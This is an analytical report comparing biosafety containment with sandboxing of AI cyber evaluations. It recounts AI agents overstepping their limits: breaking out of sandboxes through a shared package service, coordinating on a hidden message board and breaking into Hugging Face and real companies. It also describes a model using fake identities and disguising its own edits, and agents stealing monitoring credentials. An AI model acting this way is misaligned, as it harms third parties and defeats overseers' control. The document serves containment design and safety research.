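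A tester can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another, much as a laboratory can choose individual heightened measures under the WHO scheme. AISI also wrote that a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation needs a more secure sandbox, but it left technical leads and the senior people responsible for the risk to decide case by case. The toolkit covers the first three steps of the biological process well. It has less to match the fourth and sixth steps, review by people outside the project and reassessment as the work goes on.

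### AISI's decision to allow internet access

The July evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and the host isolation held. AISI also gave the agents open internet access to make the test realistic and let them download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is.

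AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The prompt did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

When given a hard task, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get in through people uninvolved in the test. It proposed malicious code to a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to real people and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read them. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the agent from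 succeeding.

The agent had evidence that it was on the real internet, but it still treated the developers it found on GitHub as part of the exercise. Its published reasoning included the thought that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Not all outside experts think AISI was wrong to allow the connection. Scientific American quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, as calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring. Both views are compatible with AISI having chosen the wrong containment level. Internet access may have been reasonable for this test, but it called for stronger safeguards elsewhere, and AISI was still using a combination of access and safeguards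 that it had approved for weaker models. A biosafety committee would make the same mistake if it let a laboratory switch to a more dangerous organism under its old approval.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation activity could resume after changes including tighter network controls. Under the new policy, staff must justify internet access each time.

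### The October replay

If Mythos 5 attacked real people only because it thought they were simulated, better information might have stopped it. AISI tested this by replaying the incident, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary so that it does not run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed the model's own descriptions of real people as simulated, then made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, while another AI system with no internet access simulated the response to each action.

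With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every attempt ended with a harmful action. When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The information changed its answers but had no effect on the attack rate.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary that said not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Testers normally put such instructions in the prompt, where they might be more effective. The result supports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions would have helped in its own incidents, but even a 3% failure rate makes a prohibition unreliable when a test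 may involve hundreds of runs.

Mythos 5's explanations also matter when choosing a containment level. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited signs that he used AI coding tools as evidence that he was not, though many human programmers use them too. Sometimes it argued that a responsible tester would never direct an agent at a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the test. The model reasoned as if AISI had already prevented it from reaching outsiders, when AISI had trusted it to leave them alone.

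In a second experiment, the researchers gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
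| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for reasoning.

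The newer Anthropic models look much safer, but they also raised the possibility more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say their data cannot separate the two.

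Anthropic called the use of fake identities in the July incident "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI treats the incident as only a configuration problem. Whoever sets the containment level still has to plan for how the model actually behaves, and UK AISI argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

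### When the test is what measures the hazard

One objection to borrowing from biocontainment is that AI testers do not know a model's hazard before they test it, whereas biologists roughly know a pathogen's. The testers would need the evaluation's result to choose its containment level.

Biologists have had to choose containment levels on incomplete evidence and change the rules as they learned more. They did not know whether the modified H5N1 viruses would spread between people, and in early 2020 they knew little about the virus that causes COVID-19. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, notes that the CDC continuously updated its guidance on COVID-19 specimens and told laboratories to grow the virus only at BSL-3. Laboratories could still run routine diagnostic tests at BSL-2, so the caution did not stop the work that hospitals needed most.

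AI testers could likewise assign an untested model to a high containment tier provisionally. They usually know how its predecessor performed and can assume that the new model is at least as capable. Strict isolation also costs them less than it costs a biologist, who may need a new building. The main drawback is that isolation can make the results less accurate. An agent that cannot download a tool a real attacker would have may fail a task it could otherwise complete.

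That error is an underestimate of what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves a capability exists, so test results set a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A failure in a sealed sandbox is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. Testers can therefore raise a model's tier after one success, but they need much more evidence to lower it.

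Staged testing can supply some of that evidence. Testers would begin in a sealed environment, then use a simulated internet, and open real connections only if the earlier results and the remaining safeguards justified it. AISI's second experiment shows that a simulated internet can reveal dangerous behavior safely, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of simulated runs without reaching anyone. AISI would probably have seen the risk if it had run a similar test before July.

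However, a short trial will catch only frequent misbehaviour. If runs were independent, a trial of ten would miss misbehaviour as frequent as Mythos 5's in July (21%) about one time in ten (0.79^10 ≈ 0.095). At GPT-5.6 Sol's July rate of 1 in 35, testers would need more than 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Simulation also becomes less informative if models recognise it, because good behaviour is then less reliable evidence. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its simulated runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models in the real incidents also wrongly believed that their targets were simulated.

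The remaining option is to rate each new checkpoint afresh. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one on AISI's company network. According to the AI news site gentic.news, it also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. Behaviour can change as quickly as skill. The rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra, but fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 0.3% with Mythos 5.1.

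A full evaluation of every checkpoint would be slow, so testers could use a short set of sealed tasks to decide whether the old containment tier is still adequate. New tools, a much larger token budget or the removal of safety training should prompt the same check, since each changes what the agent can or will do. Testers should not give Mythos 5.1 an open internet connection solely because of the fall to 0.3%. That figure measures how the model behaves, possibly when it suspects a test, and AISI's July set-up also depended on a model behaving well.

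## Barriers and the shared services that run through them

A containment tier normally calls for several barriers, so that when one fails another still holds. Extra barriers add much less protection if a shared service runs through all of them. Something dangerous has escaped both through drains that laboratories share and through internal services that AI test environments share. Users of these environments rarely think of those services as part of the containment.

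### The drains at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, at a farm in Surrey. The infected cattle were about 4.5 km from Pirbright, the only site in the UK with permission to handle the live virus. Experts did not believe the strain was circulating in nature, and laboratories at Pirbright had been using it in July. Eight farms became infected before the outbreak ended.

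The site had two main occupants. The Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded research laboratory, used small amounts of virus in safety cabinets. Next door, the vaccine company Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres. Investigators found no failure in the air systems of either that could have let the virus out. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, considered liquid waste the most likely route:

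1. Merial treated its waste with citric acid before pumping it into the drains. Nobody had checked how well the acid worked on the semi-solid cell debris from vaccine production. Spratt estimated that even if it destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the debris from two July batches, a billion infectious units would have entered the pipe.
2. The pipe crossed IAH's land, joined IAH's own drains and ended at a plant where IAH treated everything with caustic soda for 24 hours. Some of the waste probably leaked out on the way. A survey found misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots in the pipes, and a manhole that could overflow.
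3. Heavy rain around 20 July may have brought contaminated water to the surface.
4. Builders were working above the pipe on new laboratories. On 20 and 25 July, lorries carried uncovered soil from the site along the lane that the farmer used to reach his cattle.

*Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also describes this combination of events as the likely link between the site and the farm. Spratt was more cautious because nobody had shown that the soil contained live virus. Genetic sequencing could not show whether the virus came from Merial or IAH, since the farm's virus differed from Merial's at five positions and from IAH's at six. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), HSE thought live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial but found that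 the company had met its duty to pre-treat its waste.

The virus was supposed to go through two treatments before release, but the pipe between them leaked, so virus that survived the first could escape. The caustic soda plant used for the second treatment was more than 50 years old, but its condition hardly mattered for virus that leaked out before reaching it.

### Who was responsible for the pipe

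The people in charge had known for years that the drains were old. IAH, Merial, Defra (the environment ministry, which licensed the site) and BBSRC (the research council, which owned it) had been exchanging letters about replacing them since 2003. Progress was slow because of the cost, the specification, plans to redevelop the site and uncertainty over how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2007), the environment secretary, Hilary Benn, agrees that nobody had looked down the drains. IAH and Merial were still discussing who would pay for new ones.

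Spratt blamed a lack of funding. Benn disagreed, pointing out that £31 million had gone into the site and that the drains had not come up in discussions of how to spend it. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* records similar denials from two other ministers and finds Spratt more persuasive. Still, Benn's figure suggests that the total budget was only part of the problem, since each party could spend money on its own buildings and leave the shared pipe to someone else.

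They also disagreed, without knowing it, about what the pipe was for. Defra's inspectors knew that live virus might enter it and therefore counted the drains as part of the site's highest level of containment. BBSRC's chief executive, Steve Visscher, said in the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2008) that the drains had never been designed for live virus and that BBSRC had wrongly assumed both occupants killed the virus first. IAH's director, Martin Shirley, told the same committee that his institute's risk assessment had put the amount of virus coming from next door at close to zero, but Merial's site director thought it very likely that some live virus was entering the pipe. The licences were confidential, so the two neighbours did not automatically see each other's conditions.

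Everyone was relying on a barrier that belonged to someone else. Defra's regulator was confident that the final plant would kill whatever reached it. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) found that officials had accepted the danger as a "tacit risk" and that nobody had brought all the information together.

Merial got its licence back on 6 November 2007, after repairs to the drains. Thirteen days later, a faulty valve at its plant released virus into them again, and this time the drains contained it. The amount of virus may have differed between the two releases, but this is still unusually good evidence that the condition of the drains mattered. Communication had improved less than the drains, and IAH said it had not even known that Merial was making vaccine again.

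Blacksell and colleagues class this escape as an equipment failure. That is accurate for the pipe, but with new equipment alone, IAH would still not have known what its neighbour was putting into the pipe.

### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI's test environment also had a shared connection that people did not treat as part of the barrier. Its cyber evaluations ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that fetches packages from outside and passes them on. The sandboxes could reach this service, which could reach the internet. Many training and evaluation runs used the same login for it.

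OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a detailed chronology. The barriers failed in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Separation between runs | Agents began leaving messages for each other on the package service, using the shared login |
| 26 May | Block on internet access | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the service |
| 26 June | Limits on the shared login | Agents used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service |
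| 8 July | The rebuilt package service | Agents reached the internet through it again |
| 9 July | Isolation of the sandbox from its host | Two agents, working separately, each took control of the virtual machine beneath the sandbox |
| 9 July | Outbound network controls | The controls blocked one of these agents, which then got round them through the package service |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own defences | Agents broke into its production systems |

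The outbound network controls blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the package service had its own permitted route. Similarly, the caustic soda plant at Pirbright worked but was of little use because there was a way round it.

OpenAI had tried to fix the service before the break-in at Hugging Face. The service crashed on 4 July under heavy use by agents, and responders then discovered that somebody had gained administrator rights. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the parts of the service with the known flaw and brought a rebuilt copy online early on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents reached an outside website. Agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in the same product in June and July. Repairing each flaw as it was found left the sandbox connected to a service that was connected to the internet.

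Most of the activity came from agents running an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Once online, the agents found login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. They used some of these, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets. They also obtained internal credentials, four private code repositories and administrator access to one cluster of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

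The incident also involved outside organisations other than Hugging Face. The agents stored files in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached.

On 19 July, in activity separate from the Hugging Face break-in, agents took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised an alert less than three hours earlier. Monitoring is supposed to catch what the other barriers miss, but it can't be relied on to do that if an intruder can get its credentials from the same store as everything else.

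As at Pirbright, activities with different hazards also shared a service. Spratt objected to a small research laboratory and an industrial vaccine plant sharing drains, because people at one could easily misjudge what the other was discharging. OpenAI's package service handled both routine training tasks and cyber evaluations run with safeguards off. The first message on it came from an agent in a training run that was looking for a missing protein database file. Agents in the cyber evaluations later communicated the same way to share credentials and ways into other systems.

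Naming may have played a small part in both cases. One MP told Benn that calling the Pirbright pipe a drain had given the impression that its contents were safe, and "package service" sounds just as harmless.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several barriers at once. Even if such faults make up only a modest share of all failures, they can remove most of the benefit of a second barrier.

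Suppose that two barriers each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other. Write *p* for each barrier's failure rate and *b* for the shared fraction. The chance that both fail is approximately:

P(both fail) = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is an unlucky coincidence of two separate failures. With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.1% and the coincidence only 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, or eleven times the figure for independent barriers. Anyone who wants to improve on that has several options, and they are not equally good:

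| Design | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| Two independent barriers, each failing 1% of the time | 0.01% |
| The same two barriers with 10% of failures shared | 0.11% |
| A third barrier added, with the same shared cause | 0.10% |
| Two barriers that each fail half as often, 10% shared | 0.05% |
| Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time, 1% shared | 0.02% |

The third barrier barely reduces the risk, because the shared cause defeats it too. Making both existing barriers twice as reliable roughly halves the risk. Reducing the fraction of each barrier's failures that have a shared cause from 10% to 1% cuts the risk by more than 80%, without making either barrier more reliable.

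The 10% is an assumption for illustration. The accidents at Pirbright and OpenAI are examples of shared causes, but two cases that became known because they went wrong cannot show how common such causes are. The difference in rates would matter at the current scale of testing. Across 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic reviewed after its own incidents, a rate of 0.01% would mean about 14 joint failures, and 0.11% would mean about 150. These failures would also tend to occur together, since a flaw in a shared service affects every run connected to it.

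### OpenAI's new architecture

OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of each other, and that it should plan for an agent taking control of any single sandbox, service or machine. Most of its changes to the research environment reduce the shared fraction.

OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work to access the internet, either directly or through another service. The one exception is a service that provides cached copies of internet material to particular workflows. This may be a reasonable compromise, but it is the part of the design that most resembles the old one. On 26 May, agents in a training run used an earlier web cache, which gave them controlled internet access, to write to outside accounts with exposed credentials. An outside reviewer should probably examine the new service first.

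High-risk code must now run in virtual machines. On 19 July, agents escaped a software container through a publicly known flaw in the operating system kernel it shared with its host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so that flaw should no longer let agents reach the host. But OpenAI cannot rely on this barrier alone, because on 9 July agents took over the virtual machine that a sandbox was running on.

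Two layers of network isolation surround these machines, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster. They correspond fairly well to a laboratory's primary and secondary barriers. OpenAI has also added controls to stop a compromised machine or service from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents with administrator rights had opened new connections between the internet and some of OpenAI's internal systems. Without the added controls, an agent that gained those rights might have been able to switch off both layers.

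OpenAI does not say whether the two layers still share software, administrator accounts or a cloud provider. If two firewalls share an administrator password, the second can still block traffic that a faulty rule in the first lets through, but someone who steals the password can disable both. The shared fraction for the same pair of barriers can therefore differ by type of failure, and a standard should call for testers to list what their barriers have in common.

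OpenAI's most direct changes are to supporting services. It removed Artifactory, the package service, from the research environment where the incident began and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk work can reach. These changes would have done the most to prevent the July incident, because Artifactory was the main way out.

### A hazard that looks for the gap

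The calculation assumes that each barrier fails at a fixed rate. This is reasonable for a virus, which cannot search for weaknesses, but a capable agent can try one path after another until one works. An obvious objection is therefore that failure rates measured on pathogens will be far too low for agents.

The two cases support the objection. Spratt thought that the pipe from Merial had probably leaked for months or years, yet only one known outbreak followed. That outbreak required live virus in the waste, a damaged pipe and probably a lorry on a particular lane. By contrast, OpenAI's agents found a new way through a newly repaired service in about two days, and the two that took over their virtual machines on 9 July did so independently.

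OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets or harder tasks, some of which may have been impossible. Biocontainment has no equivalent of these factors, because pathogens are not given tasks or reasoning budgets.

An escape becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that about 1,200 agents worked together on the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. The agents could also share what they found, so one success was enough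 for all of them.

Agents also do not need both barriers to be open at the same time, because an agent that gets past one can keep its access and start work on the next. Some of the agents on 19 July, which ran on a different model from the earlier ones, found material left over from the previous intrusion and used it to regain administrator rights. Waste from Merial, by contrast, could escape only if it was still infectious when it reached a damaged section of pipe. Multiplying two failure rates assumes this kind of coincidence, so the method does not suit a persistent agent.

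Training can add to the problem. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, because the model sometimes earned a reward for it. The agents that built the July message board had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available, so the first leak may have helped prepare the model for the second. This differs from the leak through the Pirbright drains, where the virus that escaped in June did not make the next batch better at escaping.

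The objection does not apply to every AI incident. In Anthropic's three cases and in Meta's, the misconfigured machines were already online, so the models did not have to break any isolation. The biological record matches these cases more closely. Laboratories also plan for active hazards as well as passive ones. Spratt considered theft by an employee and concluded that a determined person would be very difficult to stop.

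A leaking drain matters only when something infectious happens to pass through it, whereas an agent searching for a way out is likely to try every service it can reach. This difference strengthens the case against shared services. It also means that testers should treat a failure rate from biology, or from a sandbox that no capable agent has tried to escape, as a lower limit on the rate for a capable agent.

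### What to put inside the boundary

Any service that an agent can reach during a run is part of the containment and must meet the requirements of the sandbox's tier. If a service cannot meet them, the agent should not be able to reach it.

The safest way to provide a package service is to copy the necessary software into the test environment and disconnect the service from the outside before the first run. Each run should have its own copy of the service and its own login, both of which testers delete afterwards. These steps would have denied OpenAI's agents both their way out and the place where they left each other messages.

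British laboratories already followed a similar rule for waste. John Stephenson of the Health Protection Agency told MPs that his agency sterilised waste from its highest-containment laboratories inside the same suite. The one exception was a vaccine plant whose treatment equipment was too large to fit, so a secure pipe carried the waste a few yards. The chemical engineer Keith Plumb likewise argues in Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* that facilities should destroy such a virus in the same building where they handle it. According to the article, it is good practice to run waste pipes above ground, where a leak would be much easier to see.

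Testers also need to check whether a second barrier is really separate. They can do this by assuming that the agent fully controls its sandbox and every service the sandbox can reach, including any passwords stored there, and then asking which barrier is left. OpenAI's old design would have failed this check even if testers knew nothing about the particular flaws, because an agent in control of the package service was already on the internet. The remaining barrier should have its own administrators and credentials, and nothing inside the test environment should be able to change its settings.

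One named person should be responsible for the whole path from the agent to the outside world, and should have the authority to stop tests and a budget for repairs. At Pirbright, four organisations spent years corresponding about a pipe that none of them had inspected. Something similar could easily happen between an AI developer, a contractor that builds the cyber range and a cloud company that hosts it.

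The rule will sometimes make a model look weaker than it is, because the collection of packages is fixed. Testers can reduce the error by letting the agent request a missing package and having a person copy it in. This is slow, and may be impractical on a run that lasts for days. A test that needs a live service should move to a higher tier, with a service that no other work uses.

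## Proving the isolation works before the test starts

Testers can put the boundary in the right place and still be wrong about whether it is closed. Biologists run a similar risk with inactivation, treatment meant to kill a pathogen so that people can handle it at a lower biosafety level. People who receive a sample declared dead work without the precautions a live one would require, so their safety depends on the declaration being correct. In 2014 and 2015, two American government laboratories discovered that they had declared anthrax dead without good grounds.

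### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in the CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory in Atlanta was preparing extracts of anthrax and seven other dangerous bacteria for a machine that identifies species by their proteins. The scientist worked at BSL-3, but the extracts were going to BSL-2 laboratories. According to the CDC (2014), the scientist used a chemical treatment that colleagues had tested on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, which can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells.

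After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist spread some of each extract on a growth plate. The scientist saw no growth after 24 hours and moved the extracts out of containment, although the colleagues who supplied the method had waited 48 hours. The plates should then have gone into the autoclave, but its door was hard to open, so the scientist put them back in the incubator. On 13 June, a second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them, which nobody would have discovered if the autoclave door had opened easily.

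The extracts that left the laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals rather than ten minutes, and the CDC thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax. Reuters reported that 84 employees may have been exposed. None of them fell ill. When the CDC later tested the full 24-hour treatment on 50,000 spores, four colonies grew. A published study had already found that this type of treatment did not sterilise anthrax.

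The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax in 2006 and afterwards introduced checks for DNA preparations. In 2014 the scientist was preparing proteins, and the laboratory had no written procedure for showing that those were sterile.

The U.S. Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah made a similar mistake for more than a decade. It used gamma radiation to kill anthrax spores, then supplied them to laboratories that were developing detectors and other defences. In May 2015, a private company found live spores in a shipment. The Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) counts 86 lots that Dugway had produced since 2004, each with a "death certificate" based on a test that had found nothing alive. When Dugway used a new CDC method to retest the 33 lots it still had, 17 contained live spores.

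Samples from the 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later counted 575 shipments. The Los Angeles Times article *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) reported that 31 laboratory workers took antibiotics and nobody became ill.

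Dugway's viability test was weak. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Dugway cultured only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of any Defense Department laboratory, and did so soon after irradiation. The Army's investigators could not rule out that damaged spores had repaired themselves after the test, so a sample that correctly passed could have contained live spores a year later. The killing method also lacked a firm basis. *Faulty protocols behind live anthrax shipments to labs* (Alexander, 2015) reported that the department's four laboratories used four different protocols.

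Official reviews reached different conclusions about the staff's conduct. The Pentagon's July review, as quoted by Inside Defense, found that they appeared to have followed their protocols correctly and that the protocols were deficient. In December, the Army reported that some Dugway staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that the anthrax was dead. But the Army could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because nobody knew enough about how to kill the spores reliably.

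The Maryland company that raised the alarm had tested its shipment only because the certificate was missing, according to a Pentagon briefing reported by BuzzFeed. Richard Ebright, a biologist and frequent critic of laboratory safety, called it gross negligence that the other recipients had not tested theirs. That seems harsh, since most of them did not normally handle live anthrax, but the certificates did give them a reason not to test.

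### What the auditors found

Such failures were more common than the regulator knew. The Federal Select Agent Program told auditors about 10 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified another 11. The Program did not ask laboratories to identify this type of incident on its reporting forms. Laboratories also disagreed about what made a method "validated", so some tested their methods much more rigorously than others.

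None of the American cases described here made anyone ill, but incomplete inactivation can kill. GAO cites two researchers in China who were exposed to SARS virus that their laboratory had not fully inactivated. They infected other people, and one person died in 2004.

New rules followed in 2017, when American regulators defined "inactivation" and "validated inactivation procedure", published guidance on testing whether anything had survived, and added "inactivation failure" to the incident form. The 2020 edition of the national biosafety manual added an appendix on inactivation, with advice on recording where treated samples go. If a method turns out to be faulty, the laboratory needs those records to find everyone who received the material.

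### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that 20 live spores remain in a vial after irradiation and a technician tests 5% of the liquid. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the part that the technician does not test. The chance that the test misses all 20 is therefore 0.95^20, or about 36%. For *k* live spores and a tested fraction *f*, the formula is:

P(miss all) = (1 − f)^k ≈ e^(−f × k)

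In this example *f* × *k* is 1, so the test sample contains one live spore on average. The approximation gives a 37% chance (e^−1) that it contains none.

The formula also assumes that every live spore in the sample grows. If damage keeps half of them from growing during the test, the technician is in effect testing only 2.5% of the vial.

| Live spores in the vial | Chance of missing all, 5% tested | Same, if only half would grow | Chance of missing all, 50% tested |
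|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 81% | 90% | 6% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 0.0001% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% | Almost zero |

The Army concluded that only testing the whole batch could guarantee that no spore was alive, but that would use up the batch. It called the legal requirement statistically unattainable and suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone.

That may be sensible for anthrax, but not for AI tests. No amount of internet access is small enough to be harmless, because an agent needs only one open path. Testers do have an advantage over the Army, because trying a network connection does not use it up. They can test every path they know about instead of a 5% sample.

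### The connection that nobody checked

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the prompt stated that there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. The prompt worked much like a Dugway certificate, giving a model that reached a real company a reason to treat it as part of the exercise.

| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
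|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's live data; deleted some records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
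| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, later realised that the target was real and stopped |

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the Opus 4.7 incident began when Irregular's engineers invented a company for the scenario without noticing that a real website used the same name. They usually check for this, but the site was little known. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, and the few that left it usually did so after hundreds of steps. Other customers' models attacked the same site, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's incidents.

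In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model, a research model, had decided to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, was much more critical. Anthropic's researchers had replayed parts of the incidents, much as AISI later did with its own. In the replays, the research model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what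 they said.

The September account also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, so weeks after the first disclosure Anthropic still lacked a complete list of the tests that had been online. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

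Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A single connection attempt from inside the sandbox could have revealed the isolation failure before any model started work, although the models' behaviour was a separate failure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. In their accounts, neither company names anyone who was supposed to check the isolation.

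### What the two companies changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluations now run by default in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the interface the test software uses to reach the model, and the passwords for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

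Next, they should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to break out, under close human supervision. They should do this offline, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, since agents given an impossible task often look elsewhere for a solution. A monitor that can end the run should watch throughout.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to give the model instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that it has no access. If the sandbox leaks, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may mislead the model about what it has found.

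The contractor's error was not unusual. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to outside systems being compromised.

Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers and to revalidate its evaluations before each run. One reason is that somebody can register a website under a fictional company's name after the engineers have checked the name. But Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for manual checks. It also says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. For those, the check has to show that only the permitted connections work.

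### Commissioning and yearly recertification

Before a new high-containment laboratory opens, engineers commission it, running the finished building to measure whether it performs as designed. The American biosafety manual calls for BSL-3 facilities to repeat such tests every year and after significant modifications. Several of the standard tests have direct equivalents for AI evaluations.

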